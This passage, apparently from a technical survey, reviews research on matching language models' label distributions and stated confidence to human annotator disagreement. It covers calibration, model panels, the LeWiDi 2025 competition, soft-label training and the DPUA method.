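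Inoshita and colleagues attribute Qwen's low JSD to caution, since it chose "neutral" more often than people did, while the other models chose "disapproval" too often. The EmoBank results support this explanation, because Qwen kept its ratings near the middle of the scale, which gave it the smallest average error but the lowest correlations with people's ratings. The explanation is less convincing for GoEmotions, where Qwen also had the highest entropy correlation. The EmoBank results concern average ratings, so they don't show whether the spread of a model's answers matches the spread among people.

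### Emotions with words of their own

The models matched people much better on some emotions than on others. For each emotion, Inoshita and colleagues correlated the share of annotators who chose it with the share of each model's answers that did. The correlations were 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. A grateful comment often contains the word "thank", but recognizing approval may require knowing what the writer is responding to and whether the tone is sincere.

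To test this explanation, they gave each emotion a "lexical transparency" score, the average of two components. The first is how similar the emotion's name is in meaning to the comments people gave that label, measured with a model that represents texts as numbers. The second is the share of those comments that contain a word listed for the emotion in a published lexicon. The score had a correlation of 0.51 with how well models matched people on each emotion. The correlation was 0.42 for similarity alone and 0.28 for the word list alone. The word-list correlation was not statistically significant, so the evidence that specific words matter is weaker than the overall correlation suggests.

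The high correlation could come entirely from comments in which everyone saw gratitude and comments in which nobody did, so this pattern doesn't show that models recognize disagreement about it.

### What a correction recovers

Inoshita and colleagues then tried three post-hoc calibration methods, fitting each on four fifths of the comments and testing it on the rest. The first was temperature scaling. The second, bias correction, subtracts a model's average excess for each emotion. For example, GPT-5.4-mini's share for disapproval was 18 percentage points too high on average, so the method subtracts 18 points from it on every comment and rescales the result. The third, isotonic regression, fits a curve for each emotion that converts the model's share into an estimate of people's share. The curve never falls, so a higher model share never gives a lower estimate.

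| JSD after each correction | None | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the JSD by 12% to 14% for three of the models, which closed about a quarter of their gap to RoBERTa. Qwen barely improved with temperature scaling and got worse with the other two methods. But even without correction, Qwen was closer to the annotators than the other models were after correction.

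These corrections can't add information that the model's answers lack. If the repeated answers split the same way on two comments, the corrected shares will also be the same, even if annotators disagree about only one of the comments. The corrections also need annotator votes on about 1,600 comments, roughly as much data as Ni and colleagues used to train small models that beat prompting on emotions.

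### Thirteen models instead of one

Another problem is that some models hardly vary their answers. In a word-association experiment, *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reports that a Qwen model gave fewer than five different first responses to each cue word over 100 repetitions at temperature 1. Its answers varied very little even at temperature 2. Models with more varied answers generally gave less typical ones. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 models on 258 cognitive science experiments and found repeated answers so concentrated that they asked the models to state distributions instead.

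A panel of different models might vary more. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested this with yes-or-no labelling tasks based on 14 political science studies, such as identifying texts about taxes or gun control. The three researchers and 13 models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, labelled the same 100 texts per study using the same codebooks. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases. The paper measured disagreement among the models with Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answered yes. It is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

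| Studies | Gini impurity, human coders unanimous | Gini impurity, human coders split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher agreement among coders | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven with lower agreement among coders | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the coders as on texts the coders agreed on. But their impurity on the divided texts was 0.250, roughly that of an eleven-to-two vote, while a two-to-one vote among the coders has an impurity of 0.444. The models were probably less divided than people would be, although three coders are too few to measure this precisely.

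Disagreement among the models also predicted how much other people would disagree. For each study, the researchers selected the ten texts with the most agreement among models and the ten with the least, and 165 crowd workers labelled them. The workers' average impurity was 0.24 on the high-agreement texts and 0.38 on the low-agreement texts. Five subject experts labelled the selected texts from two studies. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on the high-agreement texts and 60% on the low-agreement texts.

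Unclear instructions were one shared cause of disagreement. When the researchers clarified the codebook for one study, chance-corrected agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, and disagreement among crowd workers fell.

Some of the overall pattern probably comes from easy cases. In four studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, so many texts may have been off-topic in ways that both people and models recognized. A harder test would include only texts that look relevant and check whether the panel can rank them by how much people disagree about them.

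The same study shows that rerunning a single model is less dependable. Each of seven open models labelled every text ten times at temperature 1. The table shows how often a model gave the same text more than one label.

| Model | Human coders unanimous | Human coders split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
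| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. Changing the prompt worked better than rerunning it. Across 64 versions, six of the seven models were significantly less consistent on texts that divided the coders. Qwen2.5 7B was one of them, even though its reruns had shown no difference. Someone with access to only one model may therefore learn more by varying the prompt than by repeating it.

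### How many votes a panel is worth

Models in a panel tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs, counting an answer as an error if it differed from the majority of the 100 annotators. The average correlation *φ* between two models' errors was 0.391. For *k* models, a standard formula for the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

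$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

With *k* = 9, the panel's votes are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Ten votes drawn from the human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes. Having the models reason step by step lowered the panel's figure to 1.9.

An "error" here can be a defensible minority reading, but the models did not simply reproduce people's minority views. All nine models disagreed with the majority label on 51 pairs, and in about half of these shared errors they chose contradiction too readily. The panel's entropy correlated with people's at 0.30. This is a weaker result than those in political science, perhaps because ChaosNLI consists of pairs on which people had already disagreed and so has fewer easy cases.

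Using models from different developers may not help much. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. He et al., however, found much more variation between developers than within one. They found little variation when they prompted a model to imitate particular experts using those experts' writing and dissertations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, so better models could make a panel less useful for detecting disagreement.

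### Random draws and different people

When a model gives only a label, repeating the prompt produces new random draws from the same probabilities. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) points out that a higher temperature only adds randomness to the distribution the model already has, whereas annotators differ in what they know and how they interpret a text. Inoshita and colleagues also make this distinction and use sampling only to estimate a model's own distribution.

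Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, express the difference with the law of total variance. For a response *y* and a person's attributes *η*, such as expertise and attention,

$$\text{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(y \mid \eta)] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \eta])$$

The first term is how much one person's answers would vary if they answered repeatedly, and the second is how much people's average answers differ. Suppose half of all annotators would always call a comment toxic and the other half never would. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. If every annotator were undecided and equally likely to say yes or no, the first term would be 0.25 and the second 0.

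Both groups split evenly, so a model that answers "toxic" five times out of ten matches either one, and the match doesn't show which group the model resembles. The difference matters to anyone who recruits new annotators, because choosing them all from one side would change the result completely in the first case and not at all in the second. The members of a panel of models do differ in lasting ways, but those differences come from how developers trained the models rather than from the experiences that divide people.

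### What a correlation can support

If a model's answers vary most on texts that divide people, a likely reason is a shared cause such as missing context or a vague rule. The variation can then help choose texts for human review, but it doesn't justify treating the counts of each answer as shares of people. Suppose a model changes its answer once in a hundred tries on texts that split people evenly, and never on texts where they agree. Its variation would identify the disputed texts perfectly, but treating its counts as shares of people would put agreement on those texts at 99%. A model's answers may also vary for reasons unrelated to human disagreement, such as a slang word it can't interpret.

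Taking more samples doesn't solve this. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) separates the error in a model's estimate of a group's judgment into squared bias and variance. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the variance, which was already small, so the gains were modest. A single estimate was still about as accurate as the average of three to five human labels. A model can therefore estimate a group's typical judgment well even when its repeated answers poorly reflect how much the group's members disagree.

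Variation between repeated answers also predicts mistakes poorly when the text is ambiguous. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) report in *The Illusion of Certainty* that current methods for estimating a model's uncertainty work well on unambiguous questions but perform close to chance on ambiguous ones.

*Observational Equivalence* proposes a use for model disagreement that requires only a rough link to annotator disagreement. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 1,000 speeches concern fiscal policy. The models label 300 speeches positive and disagree enough on another 200 that the researcher treats those as ambiguous. Counting either none or all of the ambiguous speeches as positive gives a range of 30% to 50%. People also check a random sample of the speeches for ambiguity, so the researcher can correct the range for ambiguous speeches the models missed and clear ones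 they flagged.

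## Earlier labels from each annotator as examples

Annotators differ in lasting ways that repeated answers from one model don't capture. One person may find sarcasm in almost any dry remark, and another in hardly any. A developer can account for these differences by putting each annotator's earlier labels in a separate prompt and asking the model how that person would label a new text. Counting the answers gives a label distribution.

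The main test of this approach is LeWiDi 2025, the third in a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements. The 2021 edition covered six datasets and had few entrants, and the 2023 edition focused on subjective tasks such as detecting misogyny and hate speech. The third edition added rating scales and predictions about individual people, according to Leonardelli and colleagues. Fifteen teams submitted predictions.

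### Four datasets and two tasks

| Dataset | Task | Items | Annotators | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | Rate a reply's sarcasm from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 4 to 6 |
| MultiPICo | Decide whether a social media reply is ironic (nine languages) | 18,778 | 506 | 2 to 21 |
| Paraphrase set | Rate two questions from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Choose one or more inference labels | 500 | 4 | 1 to 6 |

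The paraphrase and inference annotators also explained their labels. Leonardelli and colleagues, who organized the competition, say it used the inference labels from before the annotators' second look, but Staliūnaitė and Vlachos describe their targets as the share of each label after it. If the organizers are right, some of the disagreement that systems had to predict came from mistakes that annotators later withdrew.

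Teams could predict each item's label distribution, each annotator's own label, or both. For irony and inference, the organizers scored distributions by Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance. They treated the three inference labels as separate yes-or-no questions and averaged the results. So on both datasets, half the score is the average error in the predicted share of annotators who chose a label.

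Rating scales need a different measure, because predicting 2 when someone answered 1 is a smaller mistake than predicting 6. The Wasserstein distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. On a rating scale, it equals

$$W(P,Q) = \sum_k |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

where *F*(*k*) is the share of ratings at or below *k*. In one item from the sarcasm data, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated the reply 1, 1, 2 and 3. The table compares two invented forecasts:

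| | ≤1 | ≤2 | ≤3 | ≤4 | ≤5 | ≤6 | Wasserstein | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Everyone answers 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Half answer 1, half answer 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.5 |

Total variation distance scores the forecasts equally, but Wasserstein distance gives a worse score to the one in which half the annotators find a plain "hi" completely sarcastic.

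For individual labels, the score is the share of wrong predictions or, on the rating scales, the average error divided by the length of the scale.

### From one person's labels to a distribution

Opt-ICL, which Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, was the overall winner on both tasks. ICL stands for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Their prompt contains a description of the task, the annotator's demographic details, randomly chosen texts that the annotator labelled earlier, and finally the new text. Each earlier text comes with the annotator's label and, where available, explanation. Within a limit of 3,000 tokens, the prompt held an average of 16 examples for irony, 29 for sarcasm, 35 for paraphrase and 29 for inference.

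Sorensen and Choi then calculated the model's probability for every possible label. They repeated this for each annotator who had labelled the text and averaged the results:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|A_x|} \sum_{a \in A_x} p(y \mid x, H_a)$$

Here *A*ₓ is the set of annotators who labelled text *x*, and *H*ₐ is what the prompt contains about annotator *a*.

They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model that had only learned to predict text, in two stages before using it this way. The first stage used more than 40 other datasets in which people's answers vary or the outcome is partly random. The second used the competition's own training data, with one person's labels in each training sequence, so the model practised inferring someone's habits from a few examples.

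The runner-up, DeMeVa, used only prompting. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave GPT-4o ten of an annotator's earlier labels and no demographic details. They asked it for the person's next label at temperature 0, then counted the predicted labels. They chose the ten examples either for their similarity to the new text or to roughly match the proportions in which the person used each label. Matching the proportions worked better for sarcasm (0.792 against 0.840) and made almost no difference for irony.

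Counting only each annotator's most likely label loses information that averaging the probabilities keeps. Suppose a model assigns three annotators a 60% chance each of calling a reply ironic, and a fourth a 90% chance. The average is 67.5%. If the model gives only the most likely label for each person, all four predictions are "ironic" and the forecast is unanimous.

### Scores against a simple baseline

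The organizers' baseline gives every item the average distribution from the training data. The third system in the table, twinhter, is a small text model from *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025* (Nguyen and Dang, 2025). Lower scores are better.

| Label distribution | Baseline | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (Wasserstein) | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 |
| Irony (Manhattan) | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 |
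| Paraphrase (Wasserstein) | 3.231 | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 |
| Inference (Manhattan) | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 |

On irony, Opt-ICL's forecast of the share of annotators who would say "ironic" was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Much of that error may be noise, because if 70% of people would say "ironic", even a forecast of exactly 70% would differ from the share among five votes by 17 points on average.

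Predicting individual annotators' labels was harder. Opt-ICL predicted a person's irony label correctly 71.1% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the baseline. No other team did significantly better than the baseline. Past labels helped more on sarcasm, where the average error was about 0.8 rating points, compared with 1.2 for the baseline.

Twinhter's lead on the small datasets may not mean that it forecasts disagreement better than other systems. Nguyen and Dang trained a BERT-type model on pairs of a text and an annotator. For paraphrase and inference, they added the annotator's explanation for that text, and they mention no exception for test items. Such explanations often nearly state the label. If the test inputs contained them, the score of 0.233 doesn't measure how well the model can forecast disagreement over a text that nobody has labelled yet. The test sets also had only 50 items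 each. On inference, the organizers counted twinhter as tied with the system that Staliūnaitė and Vlachos built from variation among explanations, which scored 0.308 without modelling individual annotators.

The three highest-ranked teams built at least some of their distributions from predictions about individuals. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding annotators' behaviour improves forecasts of the distribution, but the results on the two large datasets support this less strongly. Ignatev and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa directly on the vote shares for sarcasm, without information about who had voted. It scored 0.797, almost the same as GPT-4o with past labels. On irony, the team PromotionGo scored 0.428 without annotator information, a statistical tie with Opt-ICL. Even twinhter's 0.835 on sarcasm matches the result of a version that ignored annotators,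 and adding annotator details made the score slightly worse (0.86).

### Past labels and demographics

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of their system one at a time to find out what each contributed. These are the distances for label distributions:

| Version of Opt-ICL | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.20 | 0.449 |
| One past label instead of many | 0.851 | 0.448 | 2.27 | 0.484 |
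| No demographics | 0.751 | 0.430 | 1.17 | 0.458 |
| No training on the 40 other datasets | 0.749 | 0.450 | 1.21 | 0.418 |
| No training on the competition data | 0.963 | 0.486 | 1.15 | 0.446 |
| No added training | 0.959 | 0.507 | 1.21 | 0.427 |

Reducing each annotator's past labels to one made results worse on every dataset, and the drop was statistically significant for all results except inference distributions. The effect was largest for paraphrase, where people seem to use the eleven-point scale very differently. But on sarcasm and irony, the version with one past label kept about three quarters of the complete system's advantage over the baseline, so most of that advantage came from the text and from training on other people's labels.

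The comparison also mixes two effects, because past labels show the model both what the task looks like and how one annotator approaches it. Giving the model another annotator's labels instead would separate the two. If those labels worked as well, the model would be using the examples to learn about the task rather than the person.

Training on the competition data greatly improved predictions for sarcasm and irony but had no significant effect on the two small datasets. Without added training, Gemma barely beat the baseline on irony. The 27-billion-parameter version without added training was worse than the trained 12-billion-parameter version at predicting individuals' sarcasm and irony labels. This suggests that a developer with thousands of labels should use them for training, while one with a few hundred can do about as well by putting them in the prompt.

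Removing demographic details caused only a small but significant loss on irony and no significant change elsewhere. Age and gender are weak predictors of how someone rates sarcasm, and a few dozen of that person's ratings are more direct evidence.

Demographic information did help some fine-tuned systems. Leonardelli and colleagues report that nationality and ethnicity improved the McMaster team's RoBERTa model, and that annotator details helped twinhter most on the datasets with four annotators. With so few people, a combination of age, gender and nationality can identify a single annotator, so the model may learn the habits of one 26-year-old student rather than anything general about people of that age. Another team found that a summary of how each annotator used the labels often worked better than demographics.

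*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, offers an explanation for such mixed results. Demographics helped when there was enough training data, when annotators mostly agreed in the training data but not in the test data, and when the two sets of annotators overlapped more in their demographics. The proposed model first makes a prediction from the text alone, then uses demographics to adjust it, mainly where that prediction is uncertain. This improved results mostly on texts that annotators disagreed about.

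### People the model has not seen

Every annotator in the LeWiDi test data also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the competition therefore didn't test how well systems handle new people, which most real uses would require.

This limit affects trained systems more than prompted ones. Twinhter could learn the four inference annotators individually during training. DeMeVa's models had no such training and saw only ten labels from each annotator. DeMeVa's scores are therefore a reasonable guide to how well prompting would work for a new annotator who had first labelled a few dozen texts.

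Chen and colleagues tried to imitate individual annotators using the same four-person datasets, and their results favour real examples over descriptions. Without information about an annotator's past answers, the small Qwen model matched the annotator's inference label 47.2% of the time. Fifty earlier answers raised this to 53.5%, but a written profile based on those answers raised it only to 49.2%. For the exact paraphrase rating, the model matched 29.2% of the time without this information, 40.7% with earlier answers and 27.8% with a profile. The more accurate fine-tuned versions used hundreds of labels per person, and Chen and colleagues name new annotators with only a few examples as an open problem. Much larger models narrowed the gap between prompting and fine-tuning on several measures.

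The choice of examples may matter as much as their number. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites earlier research in which a few labels per person on highly controversial texts were enough to clearly beat a model that treated everyone alike. A developer who can ask a new annotator for only ten labels should probably choose texts that divided earlier annotators, since texts that everyone labels the same way reveal nothing about that person.

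Another option is to match new people to types. *L2CU* (2026) groups known annotators by their labelling patterns and assigns each unseen user to a group. But it defines those patterns as errors relative to a consensus label, so it would need to define them differently for texts that support more than one reading. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes a suitable design for a direct test on unseen annotators, which puts each annotator in only one of the training, validation and test sets.

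New annotators may also be unusual, and models are worse at predicting unusual people. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested several kinds of system on the largest collection so far of datasets with individual ratings. The systems generally did better on annotators who tended to agree with others, but not significantly better on those who had provided more labels. Doing worse on dissenters is a particular problem for forecasts of disagreement, because if a model predicts that dissenters will answer like everyone else, its combined predictions will show too much agreement.

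In the competition, systems were given the list of annotators who had labelled each test item, so they could add up predictions for exactly those people. A new comment has no such list, so a developer would have to choose a panel of past annotators and assume that they represent the readers who matter. Predicting a label for each panel member would also be slow. Opt-ICL took 23.5 hours on one processor to predict 18,693 irony labels, or about 4.5 seconds each. At that rate, a panel of 100 would take over seven minutes per comment, although Sorensen and Choi had not optimized for speed.

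### Uncertainty about a person and about a text

Predicting one annotator's label avoids part of the dispute over what confidence should match. Each annotator has a single recorded label for each text they labeled, so ordinary calibration makes sense again.

Opt-ICL produces the probabilities needed for this check, but Sorensen and Choi don't report doing it. For the rating scales, they assumed the probabilities were calibrated and submitted the median. For the distributions, they tried several ways of combining predictions and kept whichever scored best on the development data. On sarcasm and inference, that was a blend of the averaged probabilities and the counts of single predicted labels, which is usually more extreme than the probabilities alone. This blend may have scored best because the model was underconfident, or because measuring absolute distance to a handful of votes favours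 extreme forecasts. Ignatev and colleagues similarly complain that smoother and arguably more plausible distributions generally did worse under the competition's rules.

The competition also did not measure whether systems could identify which texts divide people. A system can improve its average distance by learning that one annotator rates everything high, even if it cannot identify ambiguous texts. Ignatev and colleagues found that their models often predicted unanimity on texts that seem straightforward but had divided the annotators. In one example, someone recalls when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators called the reply ironic. Past labels show how readily an annotator sees irony in general, but they may not help a model recognize that this question can be read as a joke.

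### Habits as a reason for disagreement

The competition scored only labels, so it provides no evidence about whether a system could explain why annotators disagreed. Systems used annotators' explanations only to improve their label predictions. Adding the explanations to the prompt improved GPT-4o's inference score from 0.44 to 0.38 when the examples matched the person's label proportions, but it worsened Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.36 to 0.44. Sorensen and Choi included explanations in the prompt and trained their model to produce them along with the labels, but they left measuring the effect to future work. Their model writes each label before its explanation, so the explanation it writes for a new text cannot have influenced that text's label.

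Past labels could still help explain disagreement in ways the text alone cannot. In the paraphrase data, Ignatev and colleagues noticed that the third annotator preferred positive ratings and often gave 0 to unrelated questions that others rated negatively. GPT-4o and the other models reproduced this pattern, and they never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it. The third annotator also gave the two questions about aliens their highest rating, a 5, so part of the disagreement over those questions may come from how people use the scale.

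A model with all four annotators' histories could report this, and a researcher could test whether the report reflects how the model made its forecast. If the model attributes a predicted split to the third annotator's generous ratings, replacing those ratings in the prompt with stricter ones should remove most of the split. If the forecast stays the same, the stated reason did not produce it.

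## Training models to state uncertainty that matches disagreement

A developer with several annotators' votes on each of a few thousand texts can train a model on those votes instead of only prompting it. The small models that Ni and colleagues trained this way often forecast disagreement better than much larger prompted models. More recent work also trains models to explain why a case is uncertain. Correcting a model's probabilities without retraining it takes less computation, so any claimed benefit of training has to be compared with the results of that correction.

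### Learning from the votes instead of the winner

Soft-label training uses the same loss as Tao and colleagues did when they fitted a temperature to votes, but it adjusts all of the model's weights. For vote shares *p* and model probabilities *q*, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

As with the temperature, a three-to-two split pulls the leading label's probability towards 0.6, whereas a majority label pulls it towards 1.

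*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes training on one label drawn at random from each item's votes in every pass through the data, which gives the same loss on average as training on the vote shares.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where uncertainty is genuine, the vote shares are the correct target, not a noisy approximation of one. That condition matters for the pair about newspaper preprints, where soft-label training would teach a model to reproduce votes that the annotators later withdrew.

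Early work used annotators' votes mainly to improve accuracy. *Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues, 2021) kept the gold label as the main target and added a second output that predicted the distribution of the votes. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 86.8% on labelling parts of speech in tweets, and from 73.6% to 77.1% on deciding whether a stem belongs to a word. Accuracy still improved when the researchers replaced the gold labels in training with majority votes, so extra information in the votes doesn't fully explain the gains. They chose not to measure how closely the second output matched the votes, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about uncertainty.

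In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained one network with a separate output for each of the 18 annotators in the Gab Hate Corpus. Only about three annotators labeled each post, but the network predicts labels for all 18, and the variance of those predictions is its measure of uncertainty. This variance tracked the annotators' actual disagreement better than the confidence of a network trained on majority labels. The network was also slightly better at predicting the majority label (F1 of 59.5 against 57.3) and took only two minutes longer to train.

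Predicting disagreement probably did not require knowing who cast each vote, because a plain network trained to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. Separate outputs for each annotator are more useful for predicting which annotators would object, but they need a lot of data per person. On GoEmotions, where 29 of the 82 annotators had contributed fewer than 1,000 labels, the method predicted the majority label worse than ordinary training did for four of six emotions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces this problem by grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group instead of each person.

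### How closely trained uncertainty follows people's

Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, fine-tuned three small text models and correlated the entropy of their predictions with the entropy of the annotators' votes. These are the averages over the three models:

| Training | Emotions | Film reviews | Hate speech |
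|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Majority labels, several models averaged | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.073 |
| Vote shares | 0.375 | 0.290 | 0.375 |

Training on the votes helps, but a correlation of 0.375 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in disagreement. Alies and colleagues also used the entropy to flag ambiguous texts. The models trained on vote shares were wrong 37% of the time, compared with 44% for those trained on majority labels and 51% for random flags. On film reviews, the majority-trained models had an error rate of 41.6%, barely better than the 42.8% from never flagging any text.

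*Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) reports smaller gains from soft-label training on texts annotated for moral and personal values, partly because it uses a stronger baseline, an average of five majority-trained models. The entropy correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.25 on arguments, from 0.29 to 0.41 on Reddit posts and from 0.51 to 0.54 on tweets. On the Reddit posts, models trained on the votes often stayed uncertain when the annotators agreed, so training had replaced some overconfidence with underconfidence.

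They also fine-tuned Flan-T5, a model that writes its answers as text. One version was trained on every annotator's labels separately, then sampled 30 times per text. On tweets, its entropy correlation was 0.003 and its accuracy fell sharply, although in theory the samples should reproduce the votes, for the reason given above. Training the same model to write how many of 30 annotators would choose each label gave a correlation of 0.478. The two training objectives are equal on average, but evidently that doesn't guarantee equal results after a limited amount of training.

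### When a model should decline to answer

A model could also use disagreement to decide when to give no label. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) combines a RoBERTa model trained on majority labels with a small second model that estimates how a crowd would vote on the same text. The first model answers only if its distribution is close to the estimated crowd vote. If both models predict a 60/40 split, the distance is zero and the system would answer a contested question, so many versions of the method add the entropy of the first model's distribution to the distance.

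They had first tried soft-label training on hate speech posts with one to five votes each, but it improved calibration only slightly. This may be partly because they converted the votes to soft labels with a softmax. If they used raw counts, the leading label would get 0.73 after a single vote, the same as after a three-to-two vote.

The researchers needed richer data to estimate the crowd's judgments better. For hate speech, they trained a separate predictor for each of the 24 annotators who had labelled more than 2,000 posts in two other datasets. For natural language inference, they used ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item. The table shows the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of items answered, where higher is better.

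| Test set | Threshold on the model's own confidence | Crowd-Calibrator, best version |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, same sources as training | 0.930 | 0.929 |
| Hate speech, Davidson dataset | 0.698 | 0.720 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.570 | 0.726 |
| ChaosNLI | 0.811 | 0.858 |

On familiar hate speech data, the crowd model did no better than a simple confidence threshold. The gains on unfamiliar data look better, but Khurana and colleagues report results for whichever group of annotators worked best on each test set. On ChaosNLI, the share of items the system could answer at 90% accuracy rose from 8% to as much as 36%. But the crowd model had trained on other ChaosNLI items, and the model used with the confidence threshold had not, so some of the gain may come from more relevant training data rather than from the disagreement recorded in it. The test set also had only 312 items.

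*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* tests whether knowing exactly how much annotators disagree helps in choosing which comments to send to human moderators. It uses 9,553 Instagram comments, each graded by five annotators for the severity of cyberbullying. The researchers sent 30% of the comments to hypothetical moderators and measured the model's accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was 77.0% when they chose comments by the model's own confidence, 75.0% when they used the true entropy of the annotators' votes, which no real system would know, and 77.2% when they combined the two. Knowing the exact disagreement was therefore of no practical use for matching the majority label.

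Accuracy against the majority label is an odd test for a system meant to avoid firm answers when the majority is narrow. For a moderator who wants to see the contested comments, a better measure is how many of them the system identifies.

### DPUA: a label, a reason and a confidence

In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a chatbot to write a label, a rationale and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Their method, DPUA, has a supervised phase called "disagreement perception" and a reinforcement learning phase called "uncertainty alignment". They tested it on three binary tasks: whether a reply is sarcastic, whether a Reddit comment expresses positive or negative emotion, and whether a post is offensive. Each text has three to six annotator votes.

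In one of the posts, someone asks why a mayor looks like "a Soy version of Justin Trudeau". Three of the five annotators called the post offensive, so its agreement score *C*, the share of annotators who chose the majority label, is 0.6.

The datasets contain no explanations from annotators. Lu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write a reference rationale for each text after giving it the majority label and the votes. Each rationale justifies the label and then names something in the text that might divide people. In the supervised phase, the model learns to reproduce all three parts of the answer, with this loss for each text:

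$$L = (C - 0.5 + 0.1)\,L_{\text{label}} + 0.1\,(1 - C + 0.1)\,L_{\text{rationale}} + L_{\text{confidence}}$$

| | Weight on label | Weight on rationale | Weight on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-to-two split (*C* = 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Unanimous (*C* = 1) | 0.6 | 0.01 | 1 |

The label therefore counts three times as much on a unanimous post as on the Trudeau post, and the rationale counts five times as much on the Trudeau post as on a unanimous one. This weighting is meant to teach the model what "offensive" means from clear cases and what causes disagreement from divided ones.

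In this phase, the model learns to copy the target confidence as text, so if the target is 0.6, it gets no more credit for writing 0.7 than for writing 0.9. The reinforcement learning phase corrects this by scoring how far the stated confidence is from the target. The model writes several answers to the same text, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

Each answer's score is the sum of two rewards. For the rationale, GPT-4o-mini compares the answer with GPT-4o's reference and grades the justification (*s*ₗₐb) and the source of disagreement (*s*cue) as weak, moderate or strong, which count as 0, 0.5 and 1:

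$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{(C - 0.4)\,s_{\text{lab}} + (1.1 - C)\,s_{\text{cue}}}{0.7}$$

For the Trudeau post, this is (0.2 *s*ₗₐb + 0.5 *s*cue) / 0.7, so naming the source of disagreement has two and a half times the weight of justifying the label. The calibration reward is 1 minus the total variation distance between the votes and the distribution implied by the answer. An answer of "offensive" with a confidence of 0.75 implies that 75% of the votes are "offensive", which is 0.15 away from the actual votes, so the reward is 0.85.

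The table applies both rewards to four invented answers to that post:

| Answer | Justification | Source of disagreement | Rationale reward | Calibration reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive, 0.95 | Strong | Weak | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Offensive, 0.75 | Strong | Strong | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.85 |
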